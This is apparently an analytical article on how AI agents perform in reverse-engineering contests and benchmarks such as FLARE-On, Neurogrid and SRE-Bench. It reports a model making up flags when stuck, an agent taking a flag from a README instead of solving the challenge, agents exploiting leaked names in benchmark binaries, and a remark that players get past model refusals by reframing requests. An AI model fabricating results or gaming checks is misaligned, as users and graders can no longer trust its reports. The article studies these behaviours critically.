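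So *x* is the remainder of 8⁷, or 2,097,152, which is 2. And 2³ is indeed 8.

For matrices, a much larger number takes the place of 10. It is the number of 4 × 4 matrices that have an inverse when working with remainders modulo *p*:

*G* = (*p*⁴ − 1)(*p*⁴ − *p*)(*p*⁴ − *p*²)(*p*⁴ − *p*³).

The formula counts the matrices row by row. The first row can be anything except four zeros, which leaves *p*⁴ − 1 choices. The second can be anything except one of the *p* multiples of the first, and the third and fourth cannot be a combination of the rows above them. Any of these matrices raised to the power *G* gives the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1. The script therefore finds a number *d* for which *ed* is one more than a multiple of *G*, so *B*ᵈ is *A*.

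SuperFashi's script verified its answer by comparing the four rows of *A*. The checker builds all four from the same 32 bytes, so they should be identical once the script has removed the constants, and they almost certainly wouldn't be if the method were wrong. The script stopped if any row differed. Otherwise, it only had to undo the scrambling steps in reverse order.

#### Where the solvers went wrong

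SuperFashi used AI for much of this puzzle, and its mistakes were instructive. It first misidentified the compression format of the libraries, then named the right one when SuperFashi asked again. It also misunderstood part of the matrix calculation because SuperFashi had forgotten to explain what one helper function did. With that information, it got the calculation right. An agent connected to a decompiler could have looked up the helper function for itself. (washi1337 never identified the compression format at all, but copied the program's own decompression code and ran it.)

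A more serious mistake was washi1337's own. Every scrambling step began with an XOR that used the table of counters, but washi1337 took this for a routine safety feature added by the compiler. Every licence entry passed when tested alone, yet the complete program always rejected the file after two or three entries, and washi1337 was stuck for a long time. Testing single entries could not reveal the mistake because the counters all start at zero, and XOR with zero changes nothing.

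An agent could easily have made the same mistake. Nishizaka and colleagues found that agents often treat their own early conclusions as facts and explain away evidence against them. In one of their puzzles, the code had the structure of one known cipher but contained constants typical of others, and agents repeatedly chose the wrong cipher. washi1337's mistake became apparent only because the original program kept rejecting the file.

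### Checking the answer

Merket described two checks from the opening night. In one, two independent decryptions gave the same result. In the other, a challenge's original checker accepted a generated input.

Comparing two decryptions is a good way to catch a slip in one of the scripts, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that both share. If an agent misread the key in the "lemon" program as 5B, two scripts it wrote would both print "mdlno". The check therefore adds less when the decryptions are less independent, as when both scripts are based on the same reading of the code.

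Readable output would be strong evidence that a decryption is correct, even if nobody repeats it. The flags from 2025 end in "@flare-on.com". A wrong key that produces random bytes would match those 13 characters only about once in 2 × 10³¹ attempts, so a decryption with that ending is almost certainly correct.

Testing an input on an unmodified copy of the original checker gives better evidence than a second script because the result doesn't depend on the solver's understanding of the code. However, some checkers accept more than one input. In the 25-digit passcode puzzle of 2025, the running total was a 64-bit number, which allows only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ totals for 10²⁵ passcodes, so on average more than 500,000 passcodes share each total. If a puzzle uses the accepted input as a decryption key, an input that passed by coincidence would produce nonsense instead of a flag.

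Easy, reliable checks are particularly useful to agents, which make many mistakes but can try again with little effort. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in ten attempts. It needs a checker to tell which answer is right; otherwise its user has up to ten different answers and no good way to choose. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent may repeat the same bad plan, but the advantage of having a checker is still large.

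The check also catches made-up answers. DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, reports that Anthropic's model made up flags when it got stuck during one contest. Such flags do little harm when the original program or the contest website rejects them immediately, but a made-up statement in a report on real malware could go unnoticed for months.

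Nishizaka and colleagues chose their puzzles partly because each had a definite right answer, which let them score the agents automatically. They note that such puzzles don't cover all of reverse engineering and that their tests left out malware analysis. An agent's record on puzzles probably overstates how well it would do on work that is harder to check.

A solver can get the correct flag without understanding the program. SuperFashi got it with AI-written code that undid the matrix power, but admitted to having "no idea why it works". SuperFashi also mistakenly described the task as a discrete logarithm, which means finding an unknown exponent, when the exponent was already known and the task was to find the matrix.

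The passcode puzzle is an even clearer case. Its total depended on a heavily obfuscated function, and when SuperFashi gave the function to Claude, the model could not work out what it did. But the function could receive only 275 inputs, one for each of the 25 positions and one for each of the ten digits at each position. SuperFashi and Wu both recorded its output for every input and used the resulting table in place of the function. SuperFashi recovered the formula only after finding the flag, as a bonus. A malware analyst might need to recover the formula, because the next sample could give the same function an input that isn't in the table.

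## Results of AI agents in other hacking contests

The puzzles in a live contest are new, so an agent can't have learned their solutions in training. Many other teams work on them under the same time limit, and the organisers keep the scores. In 2025 and 2026 several entrants said that an AI agent had played for them, so Merket's report of ninth place is one of a fair number like it. Most of these reports come from the agent's builders, and they usually describe the score more clearly than what the people did.

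### CAI at the Dragos contest

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, makes Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an agent that runs mainly on the company's own language model. In October 2025 the company entered CAI in a Jeopardy-style contest held by Dragos, an industrial-security firm. More than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 challenges about the computers that control factories and power grids. Some challenges involved reverse engineering.

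CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges, held first place between hours 7 and 8, and finished sixth. *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, by CAI's own developers (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), reports these figures and takes the scores from the official leaderboard. People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave CAI "minimal hints", though the developers don't say how many. CAI also used every hint the organisers offered and lost points for doing so. The scores below leave out those deductions.

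| Hours since the start | CAI | Best other team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 5 | 7,900 | 9,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 10,900 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

The developers paused CAI at hour 24 and attributed its sixth place to the pause, but the pause probably mattered less than they suggest. CAI had already lost the lead by hour 10, and it solved its last challenge shortly after hour 20. That left one challenge that no team solved and another, worth 1,000 points, that CAI had already failed to solve even with human help. A second day would have raised its score only if it had solved the 1,000-point challenge. The teams in fourth and fifth place also solved 32 challenges, but later than CAI, so they probably ranked higher because CAI had lost so many points by taking hints.

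The developers' headline figure is that CAI reached 10,000 points 37 per cent faster than the top five human teams did on average. That average includes one team that took more than 20 hours. Without that team, CAI's advantage is about 18 per cent. The fastest rival reached 10,000 points ten minutes after CAI.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also call all the rival teams human, but they don't describe checking whether those teams used AI. The safer claim is that CAI was briefly ahead of more than 1,000 other teams, some of which may also have used AI.

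A person can considerably affect an agent's recorded time, as the log of one reverse-engineering challenge shows. Players were told to inspect a program without running it. CAI searched the file's readable text for the word "flag" and found the answer within about half a minute, with almost no reverse engineering. The contest server received the flag 6 minutes and 38 seconds after CAI started, because the agent kept checking and a person had to submit the answer. The developers also attribute CAI's slow first two hours to short challenges that needed more human work.

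### Neurogrid

A month later CAI won Neurogrid, a 72-hour contest for AI teams run by the training company Hack The Box. The contest had 36 challenges containing 45 flags, and human-only teams tackled the same challenges in a parallel event. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI ran for about 43 hours, captured 41 flags and came first of 155 teams.

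The developers reported this result too, and one of their comparisons is wrong. In their discussion, they write that CAI scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes and that human teams needed more than 24 hours for the same score, which makes CAI about 20 times as fast. But their results section lists the slower time for 0ca, another AI entrant, not for human teams.

0ca also had a reason to be slow, because the entrant was trying to save money. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes starting with a free model and moving to stronger ones as the contest went on. 0ca came fifth with 38 flags and tried Codex, the agent Merket would later use, only on the last day. Codex solved four challenges, including a hard reverse-engineering one. With a larger budget, 0ca might have placed higher with the same security skills.

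The standard for autonomy was fairly loose. 0ca reports that the agent solved everything "without any manual intervention" and describes the human role as supervision, which included encouraging agents to try something else when they gave up. But the same write-up describes a "Human-in-the-Loop" phase, in which 0ca solved five more challenges by working interactively with a model.

According to 0ca, the AI teams together solved all but three of the 36 challenges, and the top human team solved those three. Two of them involved breaking into a running program, and the third concerned blockchain. The AI teams therefore solved every reverse-engineering challenge between them.

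### Early speed and final rank

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered CAI in five contests in 2025 and published both its best rank and its final rank in each.

| Contest | Teams | Time CAI ran | Solved | Best rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 3 of 48 hours | 19 of 20 challenges | 6th | 21st |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 3 of 72 hours | 30 of 77 flags | 22nd | 859th |
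| Dragos | over 1,000 | 24 of 48 hours | 32 of 34 challenges | 1st | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 24 hours, near the end of 64 days | 58 challenges | 14th | 21st |
| Neurogrid | 155 | about 43 of 72 hours | 41 of 45 flags | 1st | 1st |

CAI fell in the rankings in every contest except Neurogrid. At Cyber Apocalypse it dropped more than 800 places because its developers stopped it after three hours, while the other teams could keep competing for almost three more days. Its final rank there is therefore a poor measure of its ability. Its early rank is also a poor measure, because many teams may have barely started by the third hour.

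Stopping early is only part of the explanation, because agents also tend to solve the easy puzzles quickly and then slow down. At Pointer Overflow, CAI solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours but only 14 in the rest of its 24 hours running, or fewer than one an hour. The developers estimate that it would have reached the maximum score about 20 hours later, but this assumes that it would have kept scoring at its average rate. At Neurogrid, CAI similarly earned 29 per cent of its points in the first hour and 61 per cent in the first six. People slow down on hard puzzles too. At Dragos, the top five teams scored about five times as fast in the first seven hours as afterwards.

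The developers conclude from these results that Jeopardy contests are "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". That goes too far for 2025, because CAI captured fewer than half the flags at Cyber Apocalypse and its longer runs all ended with some challenges unsolved. But the claim was already close to true for most of the puzzles in a typical contest.

A high place a few hours into a contest is therefore weak evidence of a high final place, unless the player has already solved every challenge, as Merket reported his account had.

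### An AI team at BearcatCTF 2026

CTFtime, a website that collects contest results, lists a team named Orange in 20th place of 362 at BearcatCTF, a 24-hour Jeopardy-style contest held in February 2026, with 3,084 points. Claw-Stack's *Top 6%. 40 of 44 Challenges Solved*, a page by the team's own project, gives the same placing and score. CTFtime doesn't list the number of challenges solved or whether an AI solved them, so those two claims come only from the team.

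The system used three of Anthropic's Claude models. One planned the work, another wrote scripts and ran the tools, and the third kept notes on techniques that might help with later puzzles. Orange and Wu report in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that people fed in the challenges, starting with the kinds they expected to be quick, and that the system otherwise ran unattended. Choosing the order is modest help, but it matters in a 24-hour contest.

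The team's accounts differ on some basic facts. Claw-Stack's *BearcatCTF 2026 Case Study* (2026) gives the contest's length as 48 hours, twice that in the CTFtime record. It also attributes all four unsolved challenges to weak image analysis and counts one of them as reverse engineering. Orange and Wu list the four as two image puzzles, one challenge that needed web searches, and one hard binary-exploitation challenge, so it is unclear whether the system solved all seven reverse-engineering challenges or only six.

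The four challenges that Orange missed seem to have been worth a lot. The system solved 91 per cent of the challenges but scored only 70 per cent as much as the winning team, which finished 1,331 points ahead with 4,415. Unless the contest gave bonuses or deducted points for hints, that lead must have come from the four missed challenges, which were therefore worth at least 333 points each on average, compared with 77 for the 40 that Orange solved.

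The most useful part of the experiment may be the team's own rule that whenever the system solved a challenge in under three minutes, an automatic audit checked how it had found the flag before submission. One challenge required breaking into a running service, but the agent read the flag in a README file instead. The team marked that solve as cheating and told the system to solve the challenge again properly. The contest would have accepted the flag either way, as with the README flag that Merket reported.

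### Hack The Box's comparison

Hack The Box also used Neurogrid and its human-only event to compare teams with and without AI. It published the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* in March 2026 and repeated them in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* in August. The contest took place in November 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*), so the AI teams were using models from about ten months before FLARE-On 13.

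The comparison covers 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. However, AI-assisted teams were much more likely to solve at least one challenge, with 87 of 120 (73%) doing so, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams (46%).

Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. It divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged these ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose 50 per cent of AI-assisted teams and 40 per cent of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, a ratio of 1.25, while 5 per cent and 1 per cent solve a hard one, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is about 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about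 a third more overall. In the actual contest, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27 per cent for AI-assisted teams and 16 per cent for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

The advantage was smaller among stronger teams, at 1.69 times for the top 5 per cent of each group. It also varied by subject. In reverse engineering it was 2.17 times, one of the smaller gaps, and Hack The Box describes the best teams in the two groups as nearly equal there. The top 5 per cent of the 120 AI-assisted teams is only six teams, so one or two unusual entrants could change their result considerably.

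AI-assisted teams had a larger speed advantage among the top 5 per cent, where they solved challenges about four times as fast, judging by the median time for each challenge. Among all teams that solved anything, Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. The difference may arise because a few very slow solves can raise a mean without moving the median.

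Nobody assigned the teams at random, although Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison. People who could connect an agent to the contest's systems may have been more skilled or keener than the average human-only entrant, which may explain some of the gap. Hack The Box describes no check that the human-only teams avoided AI, and any that used it secretly would have made the gap look smaller. The company sells training for security staff, so its conclusion that human expertise still matters suits its business. The 36-to-32 result doesn't depend on that conclusion, but it compares just two teams.

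### Flaws in real products

Pwn2Own contestants attack real products instead of puzzles built to have a solution, and they must bring flaws that the makers don't yet know about. The organiser's schedule, Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), lists more than 60 entries for the October 2026 event in Cork, Ireland. Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026) reports that the event paid out $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown flaws.

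Ikotas Labs, a Japanese security company, was the overall winner of Pwn2Own. Its head, Satoki Tsuji, described how the team divided the work between AI and people in *AIが見つけた脆弱性を人間が「攻撃」に変える。Pwn2Own世界一のハッカーに聞く、日本勢初優勝の舞台裏* (2026), an interview with the Japanese engineering magazine エンジニアtype. AI found many individual flaws, and people figured out how to combine them into a working attack. The team used seven flaws together against one database product. Tsuji said about two was normal before AI could find so many.

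Tsuji explained that AI often fails at combining flaws because they don't fit together. One flaw may let an attacker in without the permissions that the next one requires. Experienced hackers can sometimes find a connection that isn't obvious. He also thinks that AI has made hackers more equal at finding flaws, since anyone using the same model will find similar ones, and that the best hackers now stand out by judging which flaws really work.

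Some teams at the event had used AI to find flaws but couldn't make their attacks work on stage. Tsuji said some of these attacks had worked only in the team's own test set-up. Ikotas Labs also had a failure, because a printer had newer software than the version it had prepared for. A FLARE-On player doesn't have this problem, because the checker in the downloaded file stays the same. This makes fixed puzzles easier for an agent than attacking a product that its maker keeps updating.

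At Pwn2Own, each team gets three ten-minute attempts in front of judges, but that limit doesn't include preparation, which took Ikotas Labs' five specialists three to four months. The judges can confirm that an attack works, but they can't tell how much of the preparation AI did. That information comes from Tsuji, who may overrate the importance of combining the flaws because that was largely his own job on the team. He was also describing experts assisted by AI, so his account doesn't show how far an agent would get with less skilled people.

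### What the scoreboards miss

Contest organisers have started to count AI entrants, but can count only the ones they know about. In its 2026 contest for company teams, Hack The Box recorded 93 accounts designated for AI agents across 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one such account. The company notes that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams better, since strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of the flags, but that could greatly understate how much AI did, because when a person submits an answer that an agent found, as Merket did, the flag counts as human.

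Submission logs can show some undeclared AI use. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that some entrants in a 2026 contest sent large numbers of wrong flags faster than anyone could type them. Someone who uses AI but submits only one correct flag leaves no such trace. Results against "human" teams are therefore hard to interpret, because they will understate an agent's lead over unaided people if its rivals were secretly using AI too.

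Selective reporting has the opposite effect. At Neurogrid, 33 of the 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge solved none, but the detailed accounts come from CAI and 0ca, which captured 41 and 38 flags. Teams whose agents fail have little reason to write about it. Results for every entrant avoid this problem. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* reports that five of the eight AI teams in the March 2025 AI vs Humans contest solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so CAI's score there was not a lucky exception.

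A percentile rank can be accurate and still overstate how well an agent did. Anthropic reported that Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF 2025, a contest for high-school students, which put it in the top 3 per cent. Only 6,533 of those teams solved at least one challenge, and among them Claude was in the top 5 per cent. At BearcatCTF, half the teams scored 450 points or fewer, so a team could beat most of the field with far fewer than 40 solves.

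Contest times also don't include preparation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, CAI's developers spent about 500 hours building their system, while another AI entrant spent 17 hours adjusting prompts for existing models. Merket's newsroom workflow also existed before FLARE-On opened, so his solving time excludes the work of building it.

0ca published transcripts of the Neurogrid runs, with links to the points where the agent made progress. Merket published no record of this kind. Two of the solved Neurogrid challenges have no transcript, and one of them comes from the phase in which 0ca worked alongside the model.

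## Controlled tests of AI on compiled programs

Unlike contest organisers, researchers running a controlled test choose the model, the files and the tools, and a program grades every answer the same way. The most demanding such test for reverse engineering is SRE-Bench, published in August 2026. OpenAI has reported its own models' scores on it.

### How SRE-Bench works

Zhuo Zhang of Columbia University built SRE-Bench with eleven colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose models it tests. The automatic grading leaves little room for favouritism, but outsiders can't repeat the work because the team keeps the binaries private. The team does test other researchers' models on request.

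The secrecy matters because a model may have read the source code of a well-known program during training, and can then recognise the program instead of analysing it. Zhang's team therefore spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch. The programs average about 16,900 lines of source code and fall into five groups: network programs, games, file compressors, imitation malware and firmware. The team compiled them with various settings, with and without protection against analysis, to produce 262 binaries.

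A model fully solves a binary only by completing all six of its tasks. The games are dungeon crawlers, each with six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play and aren't in the manual. The model must work out from the code what triggers each behaviour, then submit a list of moves that triggers it. The compressors can pack files but not unpack them, so the model must write an unpacker and recover six archives exactly, some of them deliberately damaged. For the malware, the model writes a clean-up tool that must remove the infection and leave everything else alone, so a tool that deletes everything scores zero.

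The team also had agents search unfinished versions for shortcuts. In one early version, the internal name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the binary, and an agent used it to find the trigger without any real reverse engineering. The team removed the name and added a check for similar leaks. They would probably also have found and removed a flag left in a README, like the one Merket reported.

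Models worked in an isolated environment with Ghidra, a debugger and other standard tools, and received no feedback on their answers. Eight models ran in a public setting, with their safety restrictions on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in an unconstrained setting, inside the companies' own agents, Codex and Claude Code, with no safety restrictions or spending limit. The 16,768 unconstrained attempts would have cost about $566,000 at customer prices, or $34 each.

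Access to tools doesn't explain the differences between models' results. *SRE Bench* (2026), a page by Vals AI, which hosts the benchmark, reports that nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation, whether the model did well or badly.

### The scores

The table shows the unconstrained results at each model's highest reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The four-attempt figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 is the sum of its results for each group of programs.

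| Model | Binaries fully solved in one attempt | Binaries fully solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | about 62% |

OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same figures for Astra and 55.9 per cent for one attempt by Sol. OpenAI describes them as percentages of tasks solved, which understates the result because they count only attempts that completed all six tasks on a binary. Counted task by task, Astra scored 97.0 per cent.

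*SRE-Bench*, a page from DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the project, calls the benchmark "far from solved" because the best full-solve rate was 31.5 per cent, which Sol achieved in the public setting. Astra, a newer model, reached 88.0 per cent, but part of that increase comes from looser test conditions.

Results also depend on the reasoning setting. Sol fully solved 5.8 per cent of binaries at its medium setting and 55.8 per cent at its maximum. Astra fully solved 72.2 per cent at medium, with about a seventh as much output as Sol produced at maximum. Two people who both say they used Codex could therefore have had very different help, even with the same model.

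In the public setting, Astra fully solved 149 (82 per cent) of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result. It often refused to continue on safety grounds, and Zhang warns against reading the 82 per cent as a success rate on all 262 binaries. If the missing results count as failures, the rate drops to 57 per cent. Oddly, Astra produced gradable results for most of the malware but for none of the games or firmware.

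An ordinary Codex user would have faced similar restrictions. OpenAI wrote at the launch that Astra would refuse more advanced security tasks, and that looser safeguards for work such as malware analysis would follow within weeks. A contest inspired by malware seems likely to trigger refusals. A player can sometimes get around a refusal by explaining that the file comes from a contest or by asking a narrower question, but that takes time.

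### One attempt and four attempts

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving any binary on any attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.88 and *k* = 4, this gives 1 − 0.12⁴, or about 99.98 per cent. At that rate Astra would miss about one binary in 4,800, but it missed two in 262.

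Two binaries aren't much to go on, but Zhang also reports how often Astra solved each binary, which makes the comparison much more useful.

| Successes in four attempts | Binaries expected if all were equally hard | Binaries observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 157 | 191 |
| 3 | 86 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 2 |

The binaries clearly weren't equally hard, because Astra solved far more of them every time than expected, and also solved more than expected only once or not at all. Its chance of success was close to 100 per cent for most binaries and much lower than 88 per cent for a few dozen.

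The same effect is stronger for Sol. The formula predicts that a model with a 55.8 per cent success rate will solve 96 per cent of binaries within four attempts, but Sol solved 68.7 per cent. Its success rate was at least 87 per cent on the network programs and compressors in every programming language, but only 1.6 per cent on games written in Rust. Trying again helps little when the chance of success is that low. A model that always solves half the binaries and never solves the other half will score 50 per cent however many attempts it makes.

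Games were also Astra's weak point. They made up only a quarter of the binaries but 81 of its 126 failed attempts, and both binaries it never solved were games. A hidden behaviour can depend on several parts of a game at once. If an agent misunderstands one of them, the behaviour doesn't appear and there is no error message, so the failed attempt looks the same as an ordinary move.

For 69 of the 262 binaries, Astra produced both right and wrong answers, and only the private grader could distinguish them. Zhang therefore treats the 99.2 per cent with caution. But FLARE-On players can usually check their answers, so the four-attempt score is the better comparison for a player with time for several attempts.

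### Programs that resist analysis

In almost half the binaries, 128 of 262, the SRE-Bench team added its own protection against decompilers and debuggers.

The protection encrypts the program in small sections, each with its own key. Some versions decrypt a section only when the program is about to run it and later encrypt it again, so an analyst who copies the program's memory gets only a fragment of the decrypted code.

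It also reacts to debuggers in a way that is hard to switch off. An ordinary program might check for a debugger and quit if it finds one, which an analyst can defeat by changing the one instruction that controls whether it quits. SRE-Bench's protection instead uses the result of the check to calculate the key, so there is no such instruction to remove, and the analyst sees only that the output is wrong. A toy version could calculate the key by XORing the number of attached debuggers with 5A. With none attached, the key is 5A and the bytes from the earlier example decrypt to "lemon". With one attached, the key becomes 5B and they decrypt to "mdlno".

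Zhang's team tested the effect of protection by compiling the same programs in the same way with and without it. In the public setting, Sol's average score fell from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Sol on the unprotected versions, at 5.33, but fell to 0.32 on the protected ones. Astra's score dropped by only 0.10, though protection raised its cost per completed task by about half.

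In Vals AI's results for individual binaries, Sol completed all six tasks on an unprotected compressor written in C, at a cost of $33.40. It completed none when the same program had one of the strictest forms of protection, at a cost of $58.53.

Protection probably doesn't explain why Astra failed completely on two games. Both used the kinds of protection that were easiest for Sol in the public setting, and Astra solved every binary with the stricter kinds at least once.

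Removing the names of functions and variables had a similarly uneven effect. The four weakest models lost between 50 and 71 per cent of their score, which suggests that they had been guessing what the code did from the names. Astra scored about the same with or without them. Most contest binaries and nearly all malware come without names, so a test on binaries that still had them would have made the weaker models look much better than they are.

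The team also hid messages in the protected programs, asking AI agents to decline the work. Sol and the older Claude Opus 4.8 determined in a single step that the messages had no technical effect. In one version, the message made the program easier to crack because it showed the agent where the protected code was.

### Small programs and human analysts

A program of 17,000 lines is large for a puzzle, and size made a large difference in the tests. Zhang's team wrote a compressor of about 1,100 lines and gave eight unprotected versions of it to Sol and the older GPT-5.5. Both models fully solved all eight, in seven minutes or less on average and for under two dollars each. They also solved all eight versions of gzip, a well-known public compressor, after the team had changed about 200 of its lines. On the full-size private compressor, Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, and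 both took more than an hour and a half on average.

These times come from one type of program, so they won't carry over exactly to a contest. But they suggest that a small, unprotected puzzle was already routine for models older than Astra, even when nobody had published anything about it.

Zhang dismisses tests that use only small programs. David and Gervais's *CrackMeBench* (2026) has 12 programs that average 36 lines, and Zhang labels them toys with textbook protection. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict how an agent would handle commercial software, but it is weaker here because some FLARE-On puzzles are also very small. The contest probably falls between the two benchmarks, with its early puzzles closer to *CrackMeBench* and its last ones closer to SRE-Bench.

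SRE-Bench compares models only with one another, but *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) provides some comparison with people. Its researchers gave people and nine AI agents the same binaries, scored their understanding in the same way and recorded the steps they took. Three agents, running GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, came within one point of the best human on both of the study's compact challenges. The other six were much less consistent.

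The people in that comparison worked without AI, and two compact challenges are limited evidence of human-level skill. The result is still relevant to FLARE-On because all three models are older than Astra. If they could match a very good analyst on a short puzzle, a newer model should be able to match one in a contest.

The agents also worked differently from the people. People tend to return to a function several times and refine their idea of what it does, while the strong agents kept fetching new code from across the program, which the study calls "greedy fetching". This works well when everything fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, because the model can still use the earlier code.

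The researchers decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9 to 39.1 per cent, depending on the group, were too big for a context window of a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Raw instructions took up about twice as much space as decompiled code. When a program doesn't fit, an agent has to choose what to read and remember what it found, and in Nishizaka and colleagues' tests agents tended to lose track of earlier evidence in long runs. Along with Astra, OpenAI introduced a partial remedy, an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after the window fills up.

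### An attack on a whole network

Astra has also done well at a different kind of hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of this type, and had models try to break into it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers reviewed the network's security and didn't plant a way in. The models ran with their safety restrictions off.

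GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Breaking into a network is a poor proxy for solving a FLARE-On puzzle. An attacker has to find a weakness in one of many machines, use it to get in and then move on to others, and may never need to take a program apart. A FLARE-On player only has to analyse a fixed file. The Zero Energy result is more useful as a second piece of evidence for the gap between Sol and Astra, from a test that OpenAI didn't run.

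### How plausible Merket's result is

Merket's article names Codex but not the model it was running. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, about three weeks before FLARE-On opened, and OpenAI planned to offer Astra to all paying ChatGPT users within days of the launch. Merket could therefore have been using Astra in Codex on the opening night. He could also have been using Sol, but not GPT-6.2, which OpenAI announced in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

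The choice between Astra and Sol makes a large difference over nine puzzles because one failure ends the run. If each puzzle were as hard as an average SRE-Bench binary, the chance of solving all nine would be the single-binary score raised to the ninth power.

| Model | One attempt at each puzzle | Up to four attempts at each puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5% | 3% |

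These figures are only a rough guide. FLARE-On's first puzzles are far easier than an average SRE-Bench binary, so Sol's chances were better than the table suggests. A person can also help an agent that gets stuck. However, FLARE-On's last puzzles may be harder than anything in the benchmark. The table also relies on scores from runs without safety restrictions and at the highest reasoning setting, and Merket may have had neither advantage.

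The times also fit Astra better. In the public setting, Astra averaged 18 minutes per binary, or 2 hours 42 minutes for nine. Sol averaged 88 minutes, or more than 13 hours for nine. Merket's account solved its nine puzzles in between 2 hours 22 minutes and 8 hours 35 minutes. Astra's average excludes the games, its hardest binaries, and the time a person needs to download files and submit flags. Even so, a solving time of a few hours is roughly consistent with Astra's benchmark results.

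Merket's report is therefore quite believable if Codex was running Astra. With Sol, the report would be surprising, but possible if the puzzles were small or he helped more than he described. The same reasoning applies to the eight accounts ranked above his, several of whose owners may also have used Astra.

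## How organisers and players responded to AI

Some of the most successful players in hacking contests now think AI has ruined the contests. A former member of TheHackersCrew, an international team that regularly placed in the top ten at major events, argued this in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) on the blog kabir.au.

The author dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Before then, players could paste a cryptography puzzle into ChatGPT and often get a solution, but it couldn't solve most hard challenges, and the time saved didn't decide contests. With Opus 4.5, agents could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Players could also easily write a program that collected the challenges from CTFd, the platform FLARE-On uses, and started a separate copy of Claude on each. A team could let this run for an hour and then work on whatever was left. In the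 author's view, the scoreboard began to measure teams' willingness and ability to use agents as much as their security skill. After GPT-5.5, it also measured how much they could spend.

Contest records support the essay's main claim, even though the essay has almost no figures and a former champion may well resent a change that makes a champion's skills less valuable.

### Scoreboards without gaps

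Debono (2026) reports in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been shrinking at every level of contest. He works for OtterSec, a security company that is offering $100,000 to organisers who try new formats. The gap can also shrink for reasons other than AI, such as easier puzzles or a change in the points awarded for hard ones.

Carnegie Mellon CyLab has more detailed records from picoCTF, its online contest for students, which lasted two weeks in earlier years and ten days in 2025 and 2026.

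| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams ranked 6–50 that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

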